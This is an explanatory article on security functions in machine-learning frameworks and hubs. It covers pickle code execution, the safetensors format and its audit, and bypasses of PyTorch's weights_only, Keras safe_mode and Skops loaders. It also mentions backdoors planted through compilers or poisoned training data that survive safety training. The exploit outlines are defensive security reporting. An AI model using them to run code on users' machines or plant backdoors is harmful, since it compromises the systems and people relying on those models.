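# Security functions built into machine-learning frameworks and toolchains

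## The software that builds and runs a model, and where it can be attacked

A machine-learning model is stored as a set of files. The largest hold its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and smaller ones describe how to arrange those numbers and how to turn text into input for them. Most organisations define, train and load models with a framework, a software library such as PyTorch, TensorFlow or Keras, rather than write their own software to handle these files. Many start with a model that somebody else has trained and shared on a model hub, a site for publishing and downloading models. Hugging Face, the dominant hub, holds more than two million models, and *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026) likens such hubs to the registries from which programmers download software packages. Model files, frameworks, hubs and the tools around them make up the model's supply chain.

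A security function is built in if it acts by default, or through a setting, in a tool that developers already use. PyTorch's `weights_only` option, which limits what a file may do on loading, is one example. The malware scan that Hugging Face runs on every upload and the two outside scanning services it has added also count, because the developer neither buys nor installs anything. A monitoring product that a company purchases separately does not. The distinction matters mostly because it affects who is protected. A default covers even people who have never thought about the threat, while an optional setting covers only those who know to turn it on. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) compares five frameworks and five hubs and concludes that most address the risks partially at best, often by shifting responsibility to the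 user.

### One model from download to service

Suppose a company wants to build an assistant for its support staff on an open model with 70 billion parameters, or weights. At two bytes each, the weights take up 140 GB. *Llama-3-1-70B-Instruct*, a mirrored copy of a model from Meta, is 141.1 GB. For the closely related Llama 3.3, PaddleNLP's *Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct Files* lists thirty weight files, nearly all between 4.3 and 4.7 GB, along with an index, an 873-byte configuration file and a tokenizer (about 16 MB) that splits text into the units the model reads. All of these are model artefacts. The configuration, templates and code distributed with the weights are called companion files. They are easy to overlook because everything in that download apart from the weights is little more than a ten-thousandth of its size.

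*Malicious AI Models Undermine Software Supply-Chain Security*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, describes the usual steps from choosing a repository to deployment. For this company, the steps are roughly as follows.

| Step | Software | Takes in | Puts out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Install | pip, Python's package manager | Package names and versions | PyTorch, the Transformers library and everything they depend on |
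| Download | Hugging Face's client | The name of a repository | 140 GB of weights, plus companion files |
| Load | Transformers, running on PyTorch | Weights, configuration, tokenizer | A working model in memory |
| Fine-tune | NeMo or a similar training framework | The model and the company's own examples | New weights, or a small adapter |
| Convert | A quantization tool | Fine-tuned weights | About 35 GB of four-bit weights |
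| Serve | vLLM or Ollama | Converted weights, tokenizer, templates | Answers over a network connection |

A developer can load a model with a few lines of Python. The instructions on Hugging Face's *Meta Llama 3 70B Instruct* page do little more than pass the repository's name to two calls, one to fetch the tokenizer and one to fetch the model. During those calls, the library downloads any missing files, reads the configuration to decide what kind of model to build, and loads the weights into it. The developer sees none of these steps, so a protection meant to work for everyone has to be built into the calls.

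Fine-tuning continues the training on new examples, in this case old support tickets paired with good replies. NVIDIA's NeMo Framework has built-in support for this. The result is either a complete new set of weights or an adapter, a small file of extra weights that the software applies on top of the original ones. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) points out that an adapter can change a model's behaviour without modifying the base weights. A check that covers only the base files will therefore pass regardless of what the adapter does.

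Quantization then stores each weight in fewer bits, so that the model fits on fewer accelerators, the chips that do its arithmetic. Many users download somebody else's conversion instead of making their own. TheBloke's *Llama 2 70B*, for example, offers converted files of a Meta model with instructions for serving them. Because a third party produced these files, nothing Meta published about its own files can confirm them. The company's fine-tuned weights have the same problem. Once training has changed the files, the company is their publisher, and any proof of origin has to start with the company.

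The serving program usually runs alongside other software. *Demystifying LLM Supply Chain Vulnerabilities in the Wild* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) divides the stack around a language model into a data layer, which stores and indexes documents; a model layer, which trains, converts and serves models; and an application layer of gateways, agent frameworks and user interfaces. It covers 529 published vulnerabilities from 77 open-source projects and places 50.3% in the application layer and 42.7% in the model layer. About two-thirds of the reports came from a single bug-bounty platform, so the split partly reflects where bounty hunters chose to look. Ordinary software flaws, such as missing access control, made up 81.5% of the vulnerabilities. Of the 98 specific to language models, 54 involved mishandled model files, prompt templates or datasets, and the most common fault among them was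 unsafe loading of a model file.

### Files, digests and signatures

Serialization turns a model in memory into a file, and deserialization rebuilds the model when a program loads that file. Some formats contain only data (names, shapes and numbers), while others contain instructions for rebuilding the original objects. Python's own format, pickle, allows those instructions to call arbitrary functions, so loading a pickle file from an untrusted source can run malicious code.

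One way to contain the danger is to check a model file against a list. A denylist blocks only what it names, so it fails when an attacker finds a dangerous function missing from the list. Model scanners, which inspect files for known signs of malicious content, usually use a denylist. A restricted loader is a loading function that uses an allowlist, which blocks everything except what it names. An allowlist usually fails by blocking something harmless, and someone must then decide whether to extend it. In Skops, a format for models from the scikit-learn library, users make that decision by reviewing and approving each unfamiliar type before the file will load, as Digregorio and colleagues describe.

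The company can't use either kind of list to check whether it has received the file that the publisher meant to send. For that it needs a cryptographic hash function, which turns input of any length into a short, fixed-length value called a digest. Changing a single bit of the input produces a completely different digest, according to the glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, and nobody can feasibly construct two files with the same digest. Hugging Face's *Llama-3.1-70B / model-00007-of-00030.safetensors* page lists a 64-character digest for a 4.66 GB weight file. If the company hashes its own copy and gets the same 64 characters, it has the same file. A manifest lists each of a model's files with its digest.

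An attacker who can replace a file on a website can often replace the digest printed next to it. A signature deals with this. The publisher signs the manifest with a secret private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. According to NIST's glossary entry for *digital signature*, the method protects authenticity and integrity and prevents the signer from later denying the act, but it does not provide confidentiality; anyone can still read a signed file. The checker also needs to know that the public key belongs to the named publisher, such as Meta, and not to an impostor. The signature proves only that the key's holder approved these bytes. NCSC New Zealand's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations*, joint guidance that the cyber agencies of eight countries released in March 2026, warns that such checks confirm only that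 a file matches its source and miss any change made before publication.

Provenance is a record of where an artefact came from and how it was made, including the source code, the inputs and the service that built it. An attestation is a signed statement about an artefact, a build or the state of a machine, and provenance commonly takes this form. SLSA, an industry specification for software supply chains, compares a plain inventory of components to the ingredients label on food, and its own requirements to the safety rules and tamper-proof seals that make the label believable. Hardware can also produce attestations. A trusted execution environment, which is an isolated area of a processor that shields code and data from the rest of the machine, can issue a signed statement of what it is running.

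A file may change after any of these checks. MITRE's *CWE-367*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, covers programs that check a resource and then use it after its state has changed. In one recorded case, an attacker could replace a browser add-on after it was verified and before it ran. For the company, the gap between check and use could last for weeks, because an engineer verifies the download, but the files then sit on shared storage and the server reads them again at every restart. Checking the files at every load would narrow the gap but slow down loading. Gan and Ghodsi (2025) report in *Sentry* that hashing GPT-2 XL on an ordinary processor takes up to 26 seconds, and that model has less than a fortieth of the parameters of the one in this example.

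### Five positions for an attacker

In *Machine learning models have a supply chain problem*, Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues identify eight points where an open model can be attacked, from an unauthorised change to the source code to a user obtaining a compromised model. Their list stops at delivery, so it leaves out attacks on the running system. Adding those and grouping attackers by what they control gives five positions.

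The malicious publisher uploads a harmful model to a hub, under their own account or under a name that resembles a trusted one. This attacker controls every byte of the upload and can sign it as validly as anyone else. SLSA's specification explicitly does not address organizations that intentionally produce malicious software. The weights themselves can be harmless. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes a publisher who takes a benign model, modifies only the wrapper code and metadata, and re-uploads the bundle for users who will mistake it for the official release.

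A tamperer alters a file from a legitimate model on its way to the user. According to Gan and Ghodsi, this can happen on the network connections on either side of the hub, on the hub itself or in the user's own storage. The attacker may need only stolen credentials. According to SLSA, an attacker used leaked credentials to place a malicious file in the storage from which users of Codecov, a software-testing company, downloaded directly. Digests and signatures work best against tamperers, provided that the file is checked after the tampering.

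The toolchain attacker compromises the framework, one of its dependencies, a converter or the service that builds them. In 2024, users who installed one published AI library unknowingly installed cryptocurrency-mining malware with it, according to NCSC New Zealand. A corrupted tool can also damage the model instead of the machine. Light Blue Touchpaper, a blog by security researchers at Cambridge, describes a compiler that detects what sort of model it is compiling and inserts a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only under conditions the attacker chooses. The company's quantization tool reads and rewrites every weight, so an attacker who compromised it could also insert a backdoor, however carefully the engineers had verified the download.

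A runtime attacker has access to the running system and could be an intruder, a dishonest administrator or an employee of the cloud provider. Such a person may be able to copy the weights out of memory, swap files between restarts or rewrite the instructions that the assistant receives with each request. Wang and colleagues examined 63,243 language-model services reachable from the internet and found at least one known, remotely exploitable vulnerability in 45.6% of them. Three projects (Ollama, Open WebUI and Dify) accounted for more than 90% of the vulnerable services. The survey dates from early 2025 and covers only services that their operators had exposed to the internet, so the 45.6% figure is not an estimate of the risk to servers on internal networks.

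The training attacker influences what the model learns without touching the finished files. NIST's (2025) taxonomy of attacks on machine learning gives the example of datasets that consist of web addresses, where an attacker may be able to buy some of the domains and replace the content they serve. Insiders have a more direct route, as when an intern sabotaged ByteDance's internal models, an incident that Gan and Ghodsi cite. An honest publisher may then unknowingly sign the poisoned model, and every digest will match. The company's own fine-tuning doesn't reliably remove the poisoning either. NIST cites research in which backdoors survived both fine-tuning and further safety training. Fine-tuning also gives attackers another chance to influence what the model learns, because the company trains on support tickets that its customers write.

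### Code that runs and models that misbehave

These attackers can do two kinds of harm. They can run code on the user's machine, typically when a program loads a model file or executes a script from the same repository. This code can steal credentials or install malware while the model continues to work perfectly. Attackers can also make the model itself give false answers on a chosen subject, suggest insecure code or obey a secret trigger, without putting a foreign program on the machine. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (2026) makes the same distinction between supply-chain attacks that inject executable malware and those that modify the model's behaviour.

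Most built-in controls address the first harm because engineers can prevent it with a rule. Whether a file can call a function on loading depends on the format and the loader. No comparable rule exists for deciding whether 70 billion numbers contain a backdoor, and even the strictest loader has to load them because they are the file's legitimate content. NIST says that scanning model artefacts helps with some supply-chain risks but that finding poisoned models requires new approaches. It suggests designing applications on the assumption that the model is untrusted.

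Digests and signatures detect both altered weights and inserted code, because either one changes the digest. They do not protect against a model that was already harmful when its publisher signed it.

Each of the two harms can also lead to the other. *Supply-Chain Attacks in Machine Learning Frameworks*, by Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz, shows how innocuous-looking code in a dependency can weaken a model's robustness, so that a software attack changes the model's behaviour. The reverse can happen when an application acts on the model's output. In 24 of the 529 vulnerabilities that Wang and colleagues collected, software failed to validate generated output, with consequences that included code execution. If the company lets its assistant run commands or query a database, an attacker may need only a misbehaving model to run code on the server.

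## File formats that store weights without code

### The program inside a pickle file

Pickle relies on instructions because Python programmers can define their own types of object, so no fixed list of types could cover everything they might want to save. *PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the Pickle Machine, which runs these instructions. It keeps its working data on a stack, where instructions add and remove items at the top. Many instructions just add a simple value, such as a number or a piece of text. `GLOBAL` and `STACK_GLOBAL` import a function or class by name and put it on the stack. `REDUCE` takes a function and its arguments from the stack, calls the function, and puts the result back. When the instructions end, Python returns the top item as the loaded object.

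A class can control how pickle restores its objects by defining a method named `__reduce__`. Python calls this method when it saves an object, and the method returns a function and the arguments to call it with. Pickle writes the function's name and the arguments into the file. In an example from Kellas and colleagues, a library uses a function named `read_weights_to_tensor` to restore its tensors, the arrays of numbers that hold a model's weights. If the saved tensor refers to a file called `weights.bin`, loading it takes four steps:

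1. Import `read_weights_to_tensor` and put it on the stack.
2. Put the text `weights.bin` on the stack as the argument.
3. Call the function, which reads the numbers from that file, and put the resulting tensor on the stack.
4. Stop and return the tensor.

The standard pickle loader doesn't check which function the file specifies in step 1, so an attacker can choose one that runs system commands and supply a command as its argument. Python already includes such functions, so the victim doesn't need to have any of the attacker's software installed. Later instructions can build a genuine model, so the user may notice nothing. According to Kellas and colleagues, people have publicised the danger since 2011.

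PyTorch uses pickle for only a small part of the files it saves. Its documentation page *Serialization semantics* describes a ZIP archive that stores the numbers as raw data in a separate folder. A single pickle file records the rest, which for an ordinary set of weights is mostly names, types and shapes. Recent versions of PyTorch restrict what that pickle can call on loading, but a simple table could hold the same information without any instructions.

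### The layout of a safetensors file

Hugging Face released safetensors, a format built on such a table, in September 2022. *Crate safetensors*, the library's reference page on docs.rs, describes the layout. The first eight bytes hold the length of the header. The header is written in JSON, a common notation for structured data, and lists each tensor's name, number type and shape, and two offsets that mark where its data begins and ends. Raw numbers fill the rest of the file, and the offsets count from the start of these numbers. The header can't exceed 100 MB. PyTorch's *Safetensors* says this limit protects against malformed files that would exhaust a computer's memory during parsing.

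A model with six weights could consist of a 2 × 2 tensor called `w` and a two-number tensor called `b`. Both use the type F32, which takes four bytes per number. If the header contains no spaces, it is 112 bytes long and the whole file is 144 bytes.

| Bytes in the file | Contents |
|---|---|
| 0–7 | The number 112, the length of the header |
| 8–119 | The header: `w` is F32, 2 × 2, offsets 0 to 16; `b` is F32, length 2, offsets 16 to 24 |
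| 120–135 | The four numbers in `w` |
| 136–143 | The two numbers in `b` |

To read `b`, a program adds its starting offset (16) to the position where the numbers begin (120) and reads eight bytes from byte 136. An attacker may have written the header, though, so the loader must check several things before it relies on these offsets:

- The header is within the size limit and fits inside the file.
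- The first tensor starts at offset 0, and each later tensor starts where the previous one ended.
- Each tensor's length matches its type and shape. For `w`, 2 × 2 × 4 = 16 bytes, and for `b`, 2 × 4 = 8 bytes.
- The last tensor ends exactly where the file ends.
- No tensor name appears twice.

The same arithmetic works for real models. An article on Zenn, a site where programmers publish tutorials, shows a header whose first tensor has 49,152 × 576 numbers of type F32. At four bytes each, they take up 113,246,208 bytes, which matches the tensor's ending offset in the header.

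### What the 2023 audit found

Early versions of safetensors skipped some of these checks. EleutherAI, a research group that publishes open models, hired the security firm Trail of Bits to review the library over five days in March 2023. *Safetensors Library Security Assessment* (Dahlgren, Hussain and colleagues, 2023) reported ten issues, none rated high severity.

One issue was in the multiplication that checks a tensor's length. A 64-bit integer wraps around to zero at 2⁶⁴, so a tensor with 2³² rows and 2³² columns would appear to contain no numbers. A file that declared such dimensions could pass the check and then crash the program that tried to use the tensor. The library is written in Rust, which halts a program when it reads outside an array, so the error could only cause a crash. In a language such as C, the same mistake could have exposed or corrupted memory.

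The loader also failed to check that the file ended with the last tensor, so anyone could append other data. The auditors used this to build files that were valid both as safetensors and as Keras, PDF, ZIP or TFRecords (a TensorFlow data format). Two programs could load different models from the same file. Comparing digests wouldn't reveal this, because both programs would have read the same file.

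By late April 2023, Hugging Face had resolved nine of the ten issues, according to Dahlgren and colleagues. The library now rejects files with extra data at the end or sizes that overflow. The remaining issue is that it accepts empty tensors, which it still does because PyTorch produces them.

Some of the nine fixes only changed documentation. Hugging Face's own loader already rejected duplicate tensor names, but Python's built-in JSON parser keeps the last duplicate and a popular Go parser keeps the first, so independent loaders built on them could read different weights from the same file. Hugging Face improved the documentation, which helps only if developers of other loaders follow it. The auditors had recommended that the next version of the format replace JSON and add a version number and a marker to identify the file type, but the format still uses JSON.

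The auditors also examined a script for converting PyTorch files to safetensors. It opened the original file with unrestricted pickle, so a malicious model could run code during conversion. Hugging Face responded with a warning and a confirmation prompt. EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* reports that the audit found no critical flaw leading to arbitrary code execution. That is a fair summary of the loader, but the converter could run arbitrary code, and the auditors left the severity of this flaw undetermined because they didn't know whether Hugging Face was running the script on its hub. The risk falls on whoever converts the file, not on users who download the converted version.

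### Faster loading

The layout also makes loading faster, which gave developers who had never worried about pickle a reason to switch. With zero-copy loading, the operating system maps the file into memory, and the program uses the numbers where they are instead of copying them into new objects. The program still has to parse the header and copy any weights that will be used on a GPU to that GPU.

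Lazy loading means reading only the parts of a file that a program needs. In the header on Zenn, the second tensor is 2,304 bytes long, and a program can read it without first reading the 113 MB before it. This matters most for large models. If a company splits a 70-billion-parameter model across eight accelerators, each process can read its share of the weights instead of all 140 GB.

EleutherAI, one of the organisations that promoted the format, reported around 100 times faster loading on a CPU. Its announcement doesn't name the model or hardware behind the figure, so other users may not see the same gain. PyTorch's own format now also offers lazy loading, through an optional setting called `mmap`.

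### Formats that restore a whole model

A safetensors file can't produce a working model by itself. The 144-byte example contains no instruction to multiply the input by `w` and then add `b`. The program that loads the file must already contain that code or get it from somewhere else. Digregorio and colleagues call a format self-contained if one loading call can restore the complete model. Such a format has to describe a computation as well as store numbers.

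| Format | What it stores | What it can express |
|---|---|---|
| Safetensors | Weights | Numbers with names, types and shapes |
| HDF5, for Keras weights | Weights | Numbers with names, types and shapes |
| GGUF | Weights, settings and tokenizer | Models whose architecture the loading program already supports |
| ONNX | Weights and a graph of the computation | Models built from a fixed set of operators |
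| TensorFlow SavedModel | Weights, a graph and optional extra files | TensorFlow computations, including some that can reach files and the network |
| HDF5, for whole Keras models | Weights, architecture and training settings | Standard layers and custom Python code |
| Pickle | Instructions for rebuilding objects | Almost any Python object or function call |

XGBoost is a library for decision-tree models. Its models all have the same fixed structure, as Digregorio and colleagues explain, so a JSON file without executable code is enough to restore a complete model. Neural networks have no such fixed structure because researchers keep inventing new layers. A format for whole networks must therefore either reject layers it doesn't support or let the file bring in code for them.

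ONNX, a format for moving models between frameworks, allows only predefined operators in its graphs, and Digregorio and colleagues note that many scikit-learn models can't be converted to it. SavedModel is far more permissive, and they classify it as allowing arbitrary code execution by design. Kellas and colleagues report that attackers could abuse operations in both formats under certain conditions, but that nobody had observed a real attack.

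A file's extension doesn't always show whether the file can contain code. Keras uses `.h5` for files that contain only weights, but its older whole-model files have the same extension and can contain Python code that runs on loading. Keras 3 warns users when they load one of the older files.

GGUF, which dates from August 2023, is popular for running language models on personal computers. It stores the weights, the model's settings and the tokenizer in one file, while the program that loads the file supplies the code for the architecture. The file can also include a short script, called a chat template, that arranges a conversation into the text the model reads. An attacker can tamper with this script.

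A self-contained format can be unsafe even if it uses JSON instead of pickle. A JSON file can name a function just as a pickle file can, and the danger depends on what the loader does with that name. Digregorio and colleagues therefore reject the common assumption that data-based formats are inherently secure for sharing complete models.

### How much of Hugging Face still uses pickle

Kellas and colleagues measured the formats on Hugging Face at ten points over about two years, ending in March 2025. They counted repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month and identified formats from file extensions. In the final month, 44.9% of these repositories contained pickle files. Repositories with only pickle models received more than 400 million downloads a month, and 29 of the 100 most downloaded models were available only as pickle.

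Repositories containing any pickle model had over 2.1 billion monthly downloads, but this figure overstates how often people load pickle. About 1.7 billion of those downloads were from repositories that also offered safetensors, and the Transformers library chooses the safetensors files when it finds both. The other 400 million or so are a better measure of the danger, although a user of a mixed repository can still open the old pickle file by mistake or with other software.

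Pickle downloads rose during the study, probably in part because the hub grew. The number of repositories above the threshold went from 2,296 to 16,661. The increase still shows that a safer alternative, available for two and a half years by then, had not displaced pickle.

The more recent *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (Hugging Face, 2026) calls safetensors the default format for distributing models on the hub and says tens of thousands of models use it. It gives no matching count for pickle, so it doesn't show whether the 44.9% has fallen.

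### Safetensors under the PyTorch Foundation

On April 8, 2026, safetensors joined the PyTorch Foundation, a part of the Linux Foundation that also hosts PyTorch and the serving program vLLM. The Linux Foundation now holds the trademark and the code repository, so no single company controls a format that many competing products depend on. Two Hugging Face employees still lead the project day to day. The file format didn't change, and existing files still work.

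The move could matter more for security if it changes PyTorch itself. Hugging Face announced that it was working with the PyTorch team to let PyTorch's core save models in safetensors. The documentation for PyTorch 2.13, from mid-2026, still lists pickle as the default for `torch.save`, the ordinary saving function. PyTorch (2026) released version 2.15 on October 28. Its release summary highlights performance and hardware support and doesn't mention a new way to save models. Simpson (2026), in *Building the Open Intelligence Layer*, expects version 2.16 before the end of the year.

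PyTorch's Distributed Checkpointing, a tool for saving the state of large training runs, gained the ability to read and write safetensors in 2025, and the release notes for PyTorch 2.8 list it as unstable. PyTorch presented the change as a convenience for people who exchange models through Hugging Face, who previously had to build their own converters. The change doesn't affect `torch.save`, which produced pickle files at least up to version 2.13. Anyone who received one of these files needed a restricted loader or had to trust its source.

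### Harmful weights in a valid file

The Linux Foundation's *PyTorch Foundation Announces Safetensors as Newest Contributed Project* (2026) says that contributing Safetensors to the foundation minimises security risks "associated with model architectures and execution". This claim is too broad because a safetensors file doesn't contain an architecture, so the format can't protect one.

The format also does not establish who made the weights. A header can include free-form text, according to an early description on docs.rs, but an impostor can enter a well-known company's name there.

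A file with a backdoor in its weights also loads, as it would with any loader. If an attacker changes one weight in the 144-byte example, the header and all the offsets stay the same, and the file passes every check. The library even accepts values that aren't usable numbers, such as infinity. When the auditors pointed this out, Hugging Face documented the behaviour and left it in place.

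## Loaders that restrict what a model file may do

PyTorch has to keep loading pickle files because its users have years' worth of them. Its `weights_only` mode replaces Python's standard pickle loader with a restricted one that permits only the operations an ordinary set of weights needs. Keras and Skops store a model's structure as JSON, but the JSON names functions and classes to load, so both need their own restrictions. In 2025, researchers published ways to run code through all three.

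### What weights_only permits

A PyTorch model is usually saved as a state dict, a dictionary that pairs each parameter's name with a tensor. Rebuilding this dictionary takes only a few kinds of operation. An older version of *_weights_only_unpickler.py*, the source file of PyTorch's restricted loader, shows how the loader handles the main pickle instructions.

| Instruction | Standard pickle | `weights_only` |
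|---|---|---|
| `GLOBAL`: fetch a function or class by name | Imports anything | Looks the name up in a fixed list and stops if it is missing |
| `REDUCE`: call a function | Calls anything | Calls only what is on the list |
| `NEWOBJ`: create an object | Accepts any class | Accepts PyTorch's `Parameter` class and classes the user has approved |
| `BUILD`: fill in an object's contents | Accepts any object | Accepts tensors, parameters, ordered dictionaries and user-approved classes |
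| `APPEND`: add an item to a list | Accepts any object with a suitable method | Accepts only Python lists |
| `SETITEM`: store a value under a key | Accepts any object that supports it | Accepts any object that supports it |

The list holds two Python containers, PyTorch's types for tensors, numbers and devices, and about a dozen functions that rebuild tensors. All of these are already in memory, so the loader never imports anything that a file names. If a malicious file names a function that runs system commands, the lookup fails at `GLOBAL` and loading stops before the file can supply a command.

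PyTorch introduced the mode in version 1.13, in November 2022, but users had to turn it on themselves until version 2.6, released on January 29, 2025, made it the default (PyTorch, 2025). In *BC-Breaking Change*, the PyTorch developer mikaylagawarecki cited the sabotage at ByteDance as one reason for the switch. The intern there had inserted code-execution exploits into checkpoints, the saved states of a training run.

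### Extending the list

A model that needs a function or class that isn't already allowed fails to load. The error message names the function or class and suggests either setting `weights_only=False`, which restores unrestricted pickle, or approving the name with `add_safe_globals`. A variant, `safe_globals`, limits the approval to one block of code.

PyTorch also provides a function that lists the unapproved names in a file before loading. It reads the file without running it, so it misses types that are created only during loading, such as some of NumPy's number types. A user may therefore approve everything on the list and still get an error.

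According to PyTorch's documentation, a file may call any function on the list, and it may create objects of any listed class and set their contents. The user approves only the names of these functions and classes, and the arguments come from the file. An approval given through `add_safe_globals` also applies to every file the program loads later, unless the program clears the list.

PyTorch's documentation recommends turning the restriction off for old checkpoints that contain a whole model object instead of a state dict. Administrators who can't edit a program can override its loading mode with environment variables. Setting `TORCH_FORCE_WEIGHTS_ONLY_LOAD` to 1 imposes the restricted loader on every call, including calls that explicitly ask for the unrestricted one. A second variable removes the restriction, but only for calls that don't specify a mode.

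### Two serious flaws in PyTorch's loader

The `torch.load` function also opens TorchScript files, a separate PyTorch format that contains a model's code as well as its weights. Zhou and Song (2025), two engineers from Alibaba Cloud, report in *Safe Harbor or Hostile Waters* that it did so even with `weights_only=True`. They found several vulnerabilities in the TorchScript engine and used them to run code of their choice, which the restricted unpickler's list did not prevent. OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025), an entry in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, rates the flaw 9.3 out of 10 and lists versions up to 2.5.1 as affected.

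PyTorch 2.6.0 fixed the flaw and also made the restricted loader the default. In all the affected versions, users had to turn the restricted loader on themselves. OSV's *GHSA-53q9-r3pm-6pq6* points out that PyTorch's documentation had told them it was safe. The flaw became public in April 2025, eleven weeks after the fix.

Zhou was also credited with the second flaw, CVE-2026-24747, which needed no forbidden function. OSV's *GHSA-63cw-57p8-fm3p* (2026) attributes it to two missing checks. The loader accepted `SETITEM` on objects other than dictionaries (last row of the table above), which a crafted file could use to corrupt the program's memory. It also did not check the number of elements a file declared against the amount of data in the file, as safetensors does for every tensor. Memory corruption can crash a program, and a skilled attacker can sometimes use it to run code.

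That flaw, rated 8.8, affected every version up to 2.9.1, according to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2286* (2026). PyTorch (2026) released the fixed version, 2.10, on January 21, six days before the advisory.

By then, PyTorch no longer described the mode as simply safe. In October 2025 it added the mode's limits to its documentation. A file may still cause denial of service by crashing or stalling the program, or corrupt memory, sometimes after loading has finished. In one example from the documentation, the user's code takes an ordinary tensor of positions from a file and turns it into a sparse tensor, which stores only the non-zero entries. If the positions lie outside the tensor, the program may read or write the wrong part of memory.

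In April, Cherny (2026), of the security company Cato Networks, announced another PyTorch flaw that overflows a memory buffer despite `weights_only=True`. *Is PyTorch's 'Safe' Loading Setting Actually Safe?*, from the newsletter Comparitech, describes a three-stage attack presented at the Black Hat Asia 2026 conference, in which TorchScript files reached a memory flaw under the same setting. The presenters demonstrated the attack on a live installation of OpenSearch, a search server. The two reports may concern the same flaw. Either way, TorchScript again provided a way around the restricted unpickler a year after the first fix.

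### Keras safe_mode

A `.keras` file is a ZIP archive whose main component, `config.json`, lists the module, class and settings for each of the model's layers. Keras imports each class and builds the layer. Most layers come with Keras, but a Lambda layer can wrap any Python code the developer writes, and Keras saves that code in the file. Before version 2.13, Keras ran the code when loading the file. Since that version, `safe_mode`, which was prompted by the Lambda layer and is on by default, blocks it.

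Digregorio and colleagues at the Politecnico di Milano tested whether loaders advertised as secure were in fact secure. They chose Keras and Skops because, among the five frameworks they compared, only these had formats that restore a complete model and also claim to be secure. They read the latest source code by hand, looking for ways a crafted file could run code when a victim loaded it with the protection on. They found six vulnerabilities, with severity scores between 7.3 and 8.7, and built a working demonstration of each.

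| Loader | What went wrong | Fix |
|---|---|---|
| Keras | The loader accepted functions from any Python module as layers (CVE-2025-1550) | Version 3.9 permits only a short list of modules, mostly Keras's own |
| Keras | A file could call Keras's internal functions, including one that turns safe mode off (CVE-2025-8747, CVE-2025-9906) | Keras accepts only objects of its own saveable type and blocks several internal functions |
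| Keras | The loader silently ignored `safe_mode=True` for old HDF5 files (CVE-2025-9905) | Version 3.11.3 applies safe mode to these files too |
| Skops | The loader checked an object's type but not which of its attributes the file requested (CVE-2025-54413) | Version 0.12.0 shows the attribute to the user for approval |
| Skops | The loader checked a module name and then used a different module (CVE-2025-54412) | Version 0.12.0 requires the two to match |
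| Skops | A function for writing model documentation fell back to unrestricted pickle (CVE-2025-54886) | Version 0.13.0 asks for explicit permission |

In the first Keras flaw, if `config.json` named an ordinary Python function where Keras expected a layer, the loader called it without further checks. The file could also supply the function's arguments through the model's connections between layers. An attacker could therefore run system commands without a Lambda layer by naming a function that executes them.

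Keras responded with an allowlist of modules, but the researchers bypassed it using only Keras's own functions. A Lambda layer may refer to an existing function by name instead of containing code. In their demonstration, the file first turned off safe mode by calling an internal Keras function that changes global settings. It then called Keras's own model loader on a second file, whose Lambda code ran because safe mode was off. Optionally, another Keras function could download the second file. A researcher at the security company JFrog independently reported the download at around the same time, so the attack has two CVE numbers.

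The third flaw was easy to exploit. Keras still opens files in the older HDF5 format, which can contain Lambda code, but it never passed the `safe_mode` setting to the loader for them. The attacker's code could therefore run without warning even when a user explicitly requested safe mode.

Google's open-source security team, which handles reports for Keras, marked this last report as infeasible to fix. It told the researchers that it "won't treat Keras safe_mode as a security boundary", meaning a barrier that a software maker commits to defending, where any bypass counts as a vulnerability. The team conceded that `safe_mode` might be a poor name, but added that it did not speak for the Keras developers. The researchers then contacted those developers directly about the flaw, and the developers fixed it.

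Neither the `.keras` format nor `safe_mode` had a CVE before this study, but Digregorio and colleagues found signs in the project's history that this was not evidence of safety. In January 2025, for instance, Keras stopped using pickle to read one type of weight file but published no advisory. Somebody had reported the problem on a bug-bounty site eleven months earlier, and the report had apparently been rejected.

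Fixes also reach users slowly. In the three weeks after Keras 3.9.0 came out in March 2025, it was the most downloaded version, but the next two were 2.15.0 (1.1 million downloads) and 2.13.1 (900,000), both from 2023. Automated systems make many such downloads, so the figures don't measure the number of users, but they show that a lot of software kept installing releases without the new check.

### Skops and the user's approval

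The Skops function `get_untrusted_types` lists the unfamiliar types that users must approve before a file loads. One weakness is that users may approve whatever they see. Two of the flaws were worse because even a careful reviewer would have seen nothing wrong.

In one case, the list showed a harmless type such as Python's integer. The loader ignored that type and followed a separate, unchecked field in the file, which led from a legitimate object through successive attributes to Python's built-in functions for running code. In the other, Skops combined a module name and a function name and showed the user the result, which could look like part of scikit-learn. When it loaded the model, it discarded the module name and took the function from Python's `operator` module, which includes a function that calls other functions.

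The last Skops flaw was in the code that generates model cards, which are pages of documentation. The generator has to load the model, and if the file was not a ZIP archive, it switched to joblib, a pickle-based loader without restrictions, whatever the file's extension. As with the HDF5 problem in Keras and the TorchScript flaw in PyTorch, the restrictions covered only one format, but the loading function also accepted another.

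### Names and trust

Whether these gaps matter in practice depends partly on how much people rely on the settings. Digregorio and colleagues surveyed practitioners through social media and direct contact, without telling them that the study was about security. Sixty-two people completed the 14 questions, and the analysis covers only the 53 who had experience of loading or sharing models. Of these, 33 gave machine learning or AI as their main field and nine gave cybersecurity.

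The respondents looked at four short scripts that load a shared model. They rated their comfort with each from 1 to 10 and explained any unease.

| Setting in the script | Average comfort | Worried about code execution |
|---|---|---|
| Keras, `safe_mode=False` | 4.5 | 44 of 53 |
| Keras, `safe_mode=True` | 7.8 | 8 of 53 |
| PyTorch, `weights_only=False` | 5.9 | 28 of 53 |
| PyTorch, `weights_only=True` | 7.0 | 13 of 53 |

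In a paired statistical test, the effect was large for Keras (0.87) and moderate for PyTorch (0.42). Some of the extra comfort is reasonable, since both settings block attacks. But half of the eight people who still worried about Keras were security specialists. Among the 44 respondents from other fields, only four mentioned code execution as a concern with safe mode on.

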